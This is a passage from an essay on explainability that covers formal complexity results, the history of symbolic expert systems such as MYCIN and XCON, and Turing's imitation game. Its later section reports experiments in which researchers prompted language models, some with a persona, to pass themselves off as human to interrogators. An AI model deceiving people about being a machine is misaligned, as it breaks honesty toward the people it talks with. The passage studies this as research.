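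A reader of a short tree might thus see four facts where three would do. This is a modest defect, but deep trees can be much worse. In a tree trained on thyroid data, Izza and colleagues found a path with 40 conditions that contained sufficient reasons of only five or six conditions. They conclude that trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their algorithm weakens this conclusion, since a lender can run it in under a second before sending the applicant a letter, but their finding still shows that printing the path is not enough.

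The algorithm finds an irreducible reason, which stops being sufficient if any fact is left out. An irreducible reason need not be the smallest. The applicant with no merits has two irreducible reasons, one being the lack of a steady income and the other the combination of high debt and missed payments. A search that starts from all three facts and discards the lack of income first will end with the longer reason, while one that discards high debt first will end with the shorter. Finding the smallest reason can require comparing a great many searches, which is why the problem is hard even for trees.

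Even an irreducible reason is hard to compute for a network in the worst case. Each attempt to discard a fact requires a sufficiency check, and for networks that check is coNP-complete.

### Ensembles and additive models

Engineers often combine decision trees into ensembles. In a random forest, many trees vote on each case, and engineers generally regard the forest as a black box even though it consists entirely of trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the four questions are as hard for ensembles of trees as for neural networks.

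Bassan and colleagues show that explaining an ensemble of trees remains intractable even if every tree has a fixed, small size. Several kinds of explanation become feasible if there are only a few trees, because the trees can then be merged into one by attaching a copy of the second to every end point of the first, and so on. Three trees with a hundred end points each produce a merged tree with at most a million, which a computer can handle, but for a hundred such trees the limit is a 1 followed by two hundred zeros.

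Linear models behave differently. Combining just two of them is enough to make explanation intractable, even when each is a short scoring formula that statisticians can read easily. Suppose approval requires both models to agree. One can refuse any total below a certain figure and the other any total above it, so together they approve only applicants whose total equals that figure. Deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem.

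Some neural networks have designs that make them easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each fact its own small network and adds up the outputs, so no fact alters the effect of another. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier result that finding the smallest sufficient reason in such a model takes a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Each check uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a network's verdict stays the same over a range of inputs. Individual checks can still be slow, since verification is NP-hard in general.

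The restriction reduces accuracy because, in many real tasks, the effect of one fact depends on another. Refaeli and colleagues proved that once the model includes interactions, even if each involves only a small, fixed number of facts, the smallest sufficient reason is as hard to find as in an unrestricted network. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse enough that the facts fall into small groups with no interactions between groups.

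The tests of the sparse design covered nine datasets. On German Credit, a standard set of loan applicants, the smallest sufficient reasons contained 31 per cent of the facts on average and took about three and a half minutes to compute. Two other methods used the same verifier but discarded facts one at a time. One produced reasons with 66 per cent of the facts in 51 minutes, and the other produced reasons with 55 per cent in 27 minutes. The reasons in these tests are weaker than sufficient reasons in the full sense, because they guarantee the verdict only while the remaining facts stay close to their actual values. A refused applicant could learn which facts were enough to keep the refusal in place if the others changed slightly, but a large change in another fact might still have led to approval.

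### Explaining a whole model or a part of it

An explanation can also describe a model's general behaviour instead of a single verdict. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares how hard the two kinds of explanation are to compute, using a looser definition of sufficiency in which a set of facts only has to fix the verdict with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The paper found that a general explanation can be easier to compute than an explanation of a single verdict.

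In the loan example, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and consider again the approved applicant with high debt and a clean record. Among applicants with a steady income, 75 per cent are approved, but among those who also have high debt, only 50 per cent are. Adding a true fact about the applicant has made the explanation weaker. A search that discards facts one at a time can therefore get stuck, because discarding two facts together may be acceptable when discarding either one alone is not.

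Bassan and colleagues proved that, for any model, matching on more facts never lowers the chance, averaged over all applicants, that two applicants get the same verdict. For example, two random applicants who match on income get the same verdict 81.25 per cent of the time, and 87.5 per cent if they also match on debt. A simple search that discards one fact at a time therefore always reaches an irreducible set. If the average is taken over a fixed set of recorded cases, this search runs in polynomial time for any model that gives its verdicts quickly, including neural networks. Under the same condition, finding an irreducible explanation of one verdict remains NP-hard for networks and ensembles.

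This result is more useful to a regulator than to a refused applicant. It can identify the facts that largely determine a bank's decisions across its records, but those facts may not explain why a particular person was refused or determine decisions about future applicants who differ from those in the records.

Other researchers look for explanations inside the network. They try to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself while the activity of the other parts is held fixed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that most methods for finding circuits test them on a sample of inputs and offer no guarantee for other inputs. They instead use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a continuous range of inputs. In tests on image classifiers, even minute changes to the input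 could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network.

As with sufficient reasons, each check can be hard to compute, and a search can require many checks. The weakest standard for a small circuit requires at least one of its components to be indispensable. A search can meet this standard with a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or about ten for a thousand components. If every component has to be indispensable, the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size, which is on the order of a million for the same network. Neither standard guarantees the smallest circuit.

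Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1, and it always equals x2. The smallest circuit is a single component that copies x2. Two other components together also reproduce the output. One copies x1, and the other is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, so the effect of x1 cancels out. Neither reproduces the output alone, so the pair is also a valid irreducible circuit. A researcher who found only this pair would have a circuit guaranteed to reproduce the output, but it would give x1 a prominent role even though changing x1 never changes the output. Several quite different circuits may meet the same guarantee.

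### Small models, typical cases and lists of rules

All these proofs concern how the work grows as models get larger, so they have little bearing on small ones. With twenty yes/no facts there are about a million possible applicants, and a computer can run a modest network on all of them and store the decisions in a table. To find the smallest sufficient reason for one applicant, it can then take every set of that applicant's facts and check every way of filling in the rest. That is about 3.5 billion combinations, which is still practical. The number of weights affects only how long it takes to fill in the table. With a hundred facts, the table would be far too large to build.

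The proofs also concern worst cases. The museum network is hard to explain because somebody built a hard puzzle into it, and a network trained on loan records may contain nothing comparable. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for model features that better predict how hard explanation is in practice. The work on sparse additive models is one example. The theorems show only that no fast method works for every network, so a bank cannot cite them as proof that its own network's refusals are impossible to explain.

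A sufficient reason can also be longer than it needs to be because it allows for people who could not exist. If a form asks whether applicants have ever borrowed and whether they have ever missed a loan payment, some possible combinations of answers describe people who missed payments but never borrowed. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method for decision trees that can use additional rules to exclude such combinations.

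Computing time is a poor guide to what people can understand. The smallest change to an input that would alter the decision can be found in polynomial time for a tree with a million questions, which nobody could read, but finding it is computationally hard for two short scoring formulas. Barceló and colleagues offer their measure as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common opinion, not as the correct definition. The two agree for trees and networks.

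The agreement does not extend to symbolic systems in general. Each hidden unit in the museum network means that a particular corridor is unguarded, so one could replace the network with a list of rules such as "if there is no guard at the north door and none at the stairs, refuse the plan". Anyone can read these rules, yet finding the smallest change that would get a refused plan accepted is still the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues proved that when any one rule in a list can trigger the verdict, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for neural networks. Expert systems usually consist of many rules rather than a single tree, so they do not necessarily share trees' advantage over networks.

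## What symbolic systems could explain: the historical record

*Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) calls symbolic AI "a completely transparent white box" because every symbol represents a specific concept and people can retrace the logic of each decision. Researchers and companies built symbolic systems for decades, and their records show what users could find out from the systems. The most thoroughly documented system is MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections.

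### How MYCIN answered questions

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its authors had drawn from specialists. One rule concludes that a bacterium is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (a term for how it reacts to a standard laboratory stain). The conclusion carries a certainty factor of 0.8, which represents how strongly the rule's authors believed it when the conditions hold. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could settle its identity and treated each condition in them as a new goal, continuing until it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply.

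*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists the facts already established, including that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and prints rule 37. Under this rule, those facts and an infection acquired outside hospital are together strong evidence (0.8) for the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, the program displays rule 3, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The doctor next types HOW and the number of the fact about oxygen, and the program cites rule 27. In response to HOW for the gram stain, it states that the doctor supplied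 that fact in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could answer the commands WHY and HOW because it stored a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The rules were combinations of 60 standard elements, each with an English template, so a simple routine could turn any rule into a sentence. These explanations were faithful to the process that produced the output, because the rule on the screen was the one the program had applied. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this method with canned text, which programmers write separately and which may no longer match the program after the code changes.

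The doctor could also ask about a question that MYCIN had skipped. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session in which a doctor asks whether the program considered that the patient might be receiving steroids. MYCIN cites the rule that would have used this fact, and then the rule from which it inferred that the patient had received none. That inference rested on the doctor's own statement that the patient's resistance to infection was not compromised. A doctor who knew that the patient was taking steroids could have found the mistake in under a minute.

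Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, separately tested whether the advice was any good, using ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer program was involved.

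| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most raters approved | Cases (of 10) in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford faculty (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and the test covered only ten cases. The raters also disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight raters, but the other four judged penicillin alone unacceptable. Still, the result is respectable for a program competing with specialists on cases chosen to be hard.

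The raters in the MYCIN trial saw only the program's prescriptions, not its answers to WHY or HOW queries, so an opaque program that prescribed the same drugs would have scored the same 65 per cent. The trial therefore gave doctors a reason to trust MYCIN's advice that did not depend on its rules being readable.

### Rules without their grounds

While building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, Clancey found that MYCIN's explanations left out the reasons for the rules. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, because it needed only the patient's age to apply the rule. When a user asked WHY, MYCIN could report only which rule needed the fact in question and what that rule would conclude.

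A doctor who knows that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth also knows when to break the rule against giving it to them, for instance if a child might die of an infection that no other available drug can treat. A student who has learned only the rule can't make that judgement. Printing the rule shows why MYCIN avoided tetracycline, but it leaves out the medical reason that justifies avoiding it.

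The rules also contained no explanation of strategy. If rule 535 came before rule 543, MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the rules in that order. In other places the order did have a medical or social reason, but the program had no record of it. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Nothing in the rule distinguished the age condition, which merely prevented a pointless question, from the alcoholism condition, which was evidence for a diagnosis.

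Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection: bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. It could explain, for example, that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. He did not think such causal accounts should replace the rules. Doctors cannot observe many of the steps, and experts facing an ordinary case tend to go straight from the findings to likely diagnoses. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't.

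Speed was another reason developers left the justification for an expert system's tactics out of the program. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that programs reasoning from first principles advanced in such small steps that they were usually too slow for real problems on the computers of the time. Practical expert systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics instead.

In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought it more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. A hospital that had to defend the tetracycline rule would have needed to ask those doctors or consult the medical literature, because the program did not contain the rule's justification.

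### XPLAIN: recording why the program was written as it was

William Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons for another medical program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but it is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. The original program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the explanation included a "factor of reduction" set to 0.67 among several lines about updating lists, but it never stated plainly that the program was lowering the dose.

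In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked Swartout their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given this answer because its programmers had used such knowledge to write the code but had not included it in the program, much as a recipe can include baking powder without an explanation of what it does.

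Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program automatically and stored the derivation. It started from two kinds of knowledge, a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained causal facts. For example, a high calcium level, a low potassium level and a high dose of digitalis all make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The domain principles were general methods, such as lowering the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as the drug.

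XPLAIN searched the causal facts for conditions that matched this principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a check for each, and linked the checks to the principle and facts behind them. When a doctor asked why the program had asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN followed these links back. It replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity, explained how low potassium and digitalis could each lead to fibrillation, and said it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

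An answer like this lets a doctor dispute the pharmacology as well as the calculation. Swartout revised some of the pharmacology himself. The old program counted advanced age and thyroid function among the factors that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. He came to think that they mainly affect the kidneys, so the body removes the drug more slowly. That is a different reason for caution and belongs in a different part of the program.

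Somebody still had to write XPLAIN's causal facts and principles, and the system could not justify them. Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN re-created major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, so it was more than a toy system, but it had few successors in practice. Almost all commercial toolkits for building expert systems adopted MYCIN's simpler method of reading back rules. Darlington (2008) found that few medical expert systems gave acceptable explanations, although doctors considered explanations important.

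### XCON and the upkeep of thousands of rules

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX computers to order, typically from about 90 components that had to fit and work together. DEC first tried to write a conventional program to configure them and failed. John McDermott then wrote one made of rules, known as R1 and later as XCON. McDermott (1981) reports in *R1* that DEC's manufacturing organisation had used it regularly since January 1980. The program needed little search because its rules were detailed enough to determine what to do at each step. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of university lecture notes, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

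By then XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder and harder to change. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, count 6,200 rules after seven years and estimate that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing XCON's successor. The product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the team grouped the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise.

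An engineer could read any of the 6,200 rules, but their effects on one another were difficult to follow. In this type of system, a rule takes effect whenever its conditions match the current state of the half-finished order. A new rule about disk drives might change that state, and so affect whether an old rule about cabinets applies, even though neither mentions the other.

Critics had warned about large programs well before XCON, as an essay in Eurozine recounts. In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky pointed out that when several people write parts of a program, none of them may understand the whole. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in 1976 that most of the original programmers have left by the time a big system comes into use, and that such systems become immune to change because any substantial modification is likely to break them. XCON supports the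 concern about understanding more than the prediction about change, since DEC modified it constantly for years, though with increasing difficulty.

### Quinlan's endgame trees and Michie's human window

The rules in MYCIN and XCON came from people, but ID3, which Ross Quinlan developed in the late 1970s, learned decision trees from examples. Chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain, were good test material because a computer could work out the correct result of every position and check the tree against it. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, notes that Quinlan's learned programs ran five times as efficiently as the best programs people had written.

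Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, described a decision tree that Quinlan's ID3 algorithm had derived from a complete set of chess endgame positions. The tree was entirely correct and quick to run, but chess experts could not understand even parts of it. Michie concluded that such a tree did not count as knowledge, and Quinlan agreed.

This was a decision tree, the standard example of a transparent model. ID3 selects questions that sort the examples, and it does not favour an order in which a chess player would think. The mathematical work on redundancy proved that paths through a tree can also contain facts that make no difference to the classification. Shapiro found that ID3 needed only 175 well-chosen examples to produce a rule that was always right for one endgame with 209,718 positions. If trees grown from so few examples can baffle experts, opacity must begin at quite a small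 size, which makes Søgaard's claim that opacity comes from size less reassuring.

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, treats intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed. He wanted programs to stay within what he called the human window. A program can fall outside it by relying on more stored facts than a person can remember or more calculation than a person can do. Shapiro used a similar test, which required that people be able both to understand a rule and to apply it in their heads to any given case. He thought that almost all programs of the day failed the second requirement.

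The computer scientist Ken Thompson had built a table with the right answer for every position in an endgame, an extreme case of reliance on memory. Michie (1985) objected that the table contained no goals, risks or tactical ideas. A player could not learn from it that White now had to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Anyone could look up a move and confirm that it was correct, but they had only more moves to learn from.

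Michie and Shapiro's concerns extended beyond chess. Shapiro cites a steel mill owned by Hoogovens, where productivity fell abruptly in 1975 after an automated control system was installed. An 18-month study found that the operators didn't fully understand how the system made its decisions. They stood back until something was clearly going wrong and intervened too late, and output dropped below that of mills with traditional controls.

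Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, was to divide a problem into parts that an expert could name and have ID3 learn a small tree for each. The endgame he chose, a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and rook, was hard even for players of international master standard. His solution used nine trees, which covered questions such as whether White faced a threat of checkmate and whether Black could attack two pieces at once. Together they classified every position correctly, and Shapiro could translate them into a tutorial for human players. The trees were readable because people had chosen the parts, which was slow, skilled work that ID3 could not do.

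### Could a grandmaster trace Deep Blue's moves?

Abiri's example of a transparent expert system was Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The footnote cites a 2019 *Forbes* column, which describes a library of "Bayesian networks, or decision trees" and says programmers could audit the machine's choices afterwards. This is a poor description of Deep Blue, which chose its moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the positions they led to. The column may have mistaken a game tree, whose branches are possible moves, for a decision tree.

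Suppose that in such a search White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. From White's point of view, the positions after Black's replies to A score +3 and −1, and those after the replies to B score +1 and +0.5. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5, and the machine plays B. The explanation for choosing B therefore includes Black's best reply to A, even though that reply is never played.

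Deep Blue repeated these comparisons over a tree many moves deep, covering some 36 billion positions in three minutes at its usual speed. It skipped branches that could not affect the result. Without such shortcuts the task would be hopeless, because a complete chess tree contains about 10¹²⁰ games, according to the essay in Eurozine.

Deep Blue's scores came from an evaluation function, a formula that added up values for some 8,000 features of a position. Its designers included features that chess players would recognize, such as king safety and rook placement, and set many of the values by hand. A grandmaster with access to the machine could have checked which features contributed to a position's score. They could also have read the sequence of moves that Deep Blue predicted for both sides, which is often a good summary of why a move is strong.

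That is more than anyone could get from AlphaGo's weights, so Abiri's contrast has some basis. But the sequence is one line out of billions. It shows the play the machine predicted after its chosen move and leaves out nearly all the comparisons that led to that choice. In Michie's terms, Deep Blue was far outside the human window because it calculated so much. With XCON, the difficulty was instead that the rules themselves were too many and too entangled to survey.

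### Why symbolic systems lost ground

These systems only partly fit Kalmykov and Kalmykov's description of a "completely transparent white box". Where people had written the rules, the parts had names, and a user of a program like MYCIN could follow the steps to a conclusion. This is an advantage over a neural network, and it let doctors find particular mistakes. But the reasons for the rules were usually missing, and nobody had an overview of the largest systems. To provide more of either, engineers would have had to write down more knowledge, which was already the most expensive part of the work.

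Shapiro reports that one tested rule per person per day counted as adequate progress, even when the expert was regularly available. At that rate, XCON's yearly changes alone would have occupied about a dozen people full-time. A chess grandmaster is estimated to know about 50,000 patterns. A pattern is not quite the same as a rule, but writing that many rules would take one person about two hundred years.

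More staff would not have solved the problem, because experts often don't know how they reach their conclusions. In Shapiro's example, a chemical company hires a specialist to interpret readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument for identifying substances, not to explain how they do it. Abiri cites this difficulty as one reason the field turned from hand-written knowledge to machine learning.

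The rules were also brittle and could fail badly on cases that the people who wrote them had not foreseen. Bobrow and colleagues complained that systems like MYCIN often did not indicate the limits of their knowledge. Programmers could add warnings, such as a message that a patient was too young for the program, but they had to anticipate each limit. Swartout hoped that explanations would help, since a user who read the reasoning might notice that it did not fit the case, but this works only if the user knows enough to recognize the mismatch.

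Learning rules from examples avoided much of the expense, as symbolic AI researchers were among the first to show. Around 1980, Ryszard Michalski compared two expert systems for diagnosing soybean diseases. One used rules from plant pathologists, and the other used rules that a computer had learned from recorded cases. The learned rules were cheaper to produce and more accurate. Specialists could still read and check them, but Shapiro judged them less than ideal for this and doubted that learned rules would stay readable on harder problems.

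## Whether opaque systems won Turing's imitation game: texts and experiments

Before anyone had built an expert system, Turing (1950) estimated in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* how much work it would take to write a machine's knowledge by hand. He guessed that a machine could play his imitation game well with storage for about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might complete the program if they discarded nothing. He thought "some more expeditious method" was desirable and proposed a machine that learns.

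The programs that now play the imitation game best did learn, and they are neural networks. This suggests an argument about opacity. The game tests only outward behaviour, and a field that rewards behaviour will keep whichever systems behave best, however they work. Trained networks behave best, so the field has ended up with systems that nobody had to understand.

*Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman stated the rule that a judge may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing agreed. Turing also compared an experimenter who tries out one learning machine after another with natural selection. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence that trained networks now win the imitation game.

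The conclusion may mean only that the game allows opaque systems to win, or it may mean that a machine must be opaque to win, which is much harder to show.

### Turing on machines their makers do not understand

In Turing's original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and give typewritten answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

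Turing wanted the rules to admit a working machine even if its builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because their method was largely experimental. He also wanted to allow every engineering technique and to exclude people born in the usual way. These wishes conflicted, since someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell and enter the result as a machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. This still allowed machines that their builders could not fully explain, because a digital computer can run a program that learns.

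Turing proposed imitating a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build a simple child machine, teach it, see how well it learned and then try an altered version. He likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Part of the teaching would use a punishment signal, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal, which would make it more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

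Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Because many solutions would probably do, as with the loan network's weights, he preferred to search partly at random. The teacher would therefore often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, programmers work hard to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In a text from about 1951 that Proudfoot quotes, Turing said that the machine's schoolmaster should be highly competent but must not know the details of its workings.

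This fits engineers working with trained networks today, but Turing was not thinking only of networks. One child machine he considered would have a complete system of logical inference built in. It would store propositions and label each one, for example as an established fact, a conjecture or a statement by an authority. When the teacher said "Do your homework now", the machine would record that the teacher had said so, combine this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and start the homework. Anyone could read those propositions, but the teacher might still lose track of them as the machine learned more, just as chess experts could not follow the decision trees that Quinlan's program had learned.

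### Intelligence and the judge's ignorance

Turing had made a stronger connection between opacity and intelligence in a 1948 report, unpublished in his lifetime. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people might disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one had found out its rules. In the 1952 discussion, he similarly said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

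If Turing was right about this, opacity could help a machine win. But only the judge needs to be ignorant of how the machine works, and the builder may understand it completely. In the first version of the imitation game, at the end of the 1948 report, a weak chess player competes against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person in another room carries out by hand. Turing had tried something like this and thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had. The operator had all the machine's rules on paper, and they could confuse the player only because he couldn't see them.

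Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) point out in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that the game tests the moves a search produces, not the search itself. They also suggest that Turing wanted weak players because their thinking is closer to what the machine does. Weak players depend more on searching through possible moves, while strong players recognise familiar positions.

In another example from his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a new number. Turing could have removed this opacity by sharing the program, so it came from secrecy and was not intrinsic.

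### Behaviour or the judge's response

Many readers have taken the game to express behaviourism, here the view that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. They include the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's Manchester colleague Wolfe Mays and his biographer Andrew Hodges. Proudfoot disagrees, arguing that a behaviourist could test the machine with a series of tasks, without deception or a human rival. Turing's game measures how often the interrogator is wrong, and a gullible interrogator may be wrong even if the machine behaves nothing like a person.

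Proudfoot compares intelligence in Turing's sense to colour. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, on Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about anything. Its behaviour and inner workings would not be enough without the interrogator's response.

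This reading changes the argument about opacity more than it refutes it. Nobody looks inside the machine on Proudfoot's account either. Turing even excluded judges who might have guessed what was inside. He specified an average interrogator in 1950 and, as Temtsin and Bartneck note, in 1952 a jury with no expertise about machines. But a program wins the game by convincing ordinary people in conversation, and the most convincing program need not be the most capable one.

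### The experiments

Jones and Bergen had interrogators chat with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then choose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Together they played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

Three of the programs were large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, which runs on hand-written rules. It detects keywords and turns the user's words into a reply. A user who types that they are sad may get a question about how long they have been sad. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could tell a weak program from a human.

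The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
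|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would choose the program half the time. The interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed with. The 73 per cent figure first appeared in the 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

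Turing's own, less demanding forecast was that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, which is within that limit, and 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The language models were no easier to identify in the longer games. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

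Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to fail in Finland because training data contain much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They registered this prediction in advance and tested ChatGPT 5.2 in games with no time limit, which lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The prediction failed, though 36 games are too few to rule out that judges can spot the machine about two-thirds of the time.

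Machines have failed other tests. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which interrogators identified the program more than 90 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen cite a study by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, who objected that none of the studies reporting a pass had applied Turing's instructions faithfully. They tested GPT-4-Turbo without a time limit, and all but one participant identified the machine. The model was older than GPT-4.5, which may alone explain the difference. Lack of time probably doesn't explain it, given the long games in Finland.

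### What the persona prompt contributed

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the network's weights, so the network was just as opaque with the persona as without it. Being a large trained network was clearly not enough to win, since without the persona neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better in either group than ELIZA, whose rules anyone can read.

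Jones and Bergen found the winning combination by testing five prompts and seven models and keeping what worked best, so they selected the prompt by its output too. They don't think the need for a prompt undermines the result, because ELIZA also depends on instructions that a person wrote, and developers could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. They consider it significant that the models failed with the plainer prompt, which stated that they were in a Turing test. Apparently the models could not easily determine what would seem human without more guidance.

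That limitation may already be outdated. In the Finnish test, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a suitable role prompt. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

The winning system was partly transparent because the prompt, whoever writes it, is plain text that anyone can inspect. If a lawyer asked why the program used slang, its operator could point to the instruction to do so. But the prompt does not explain how the network turned a general description of a shy teenager into a particular reply. ELIZA could not have used such a description, so the program needed the opaque network as well as the readable prompt.

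### Levesque's complaint about tricks

Hector Levesque, a researcher in the symbolic tradition, has argued that the imitation game rewards trickery. A program has to pretend to be a person, and it can do much of this with jokes, evasions and changes of subject that require little intelligence.

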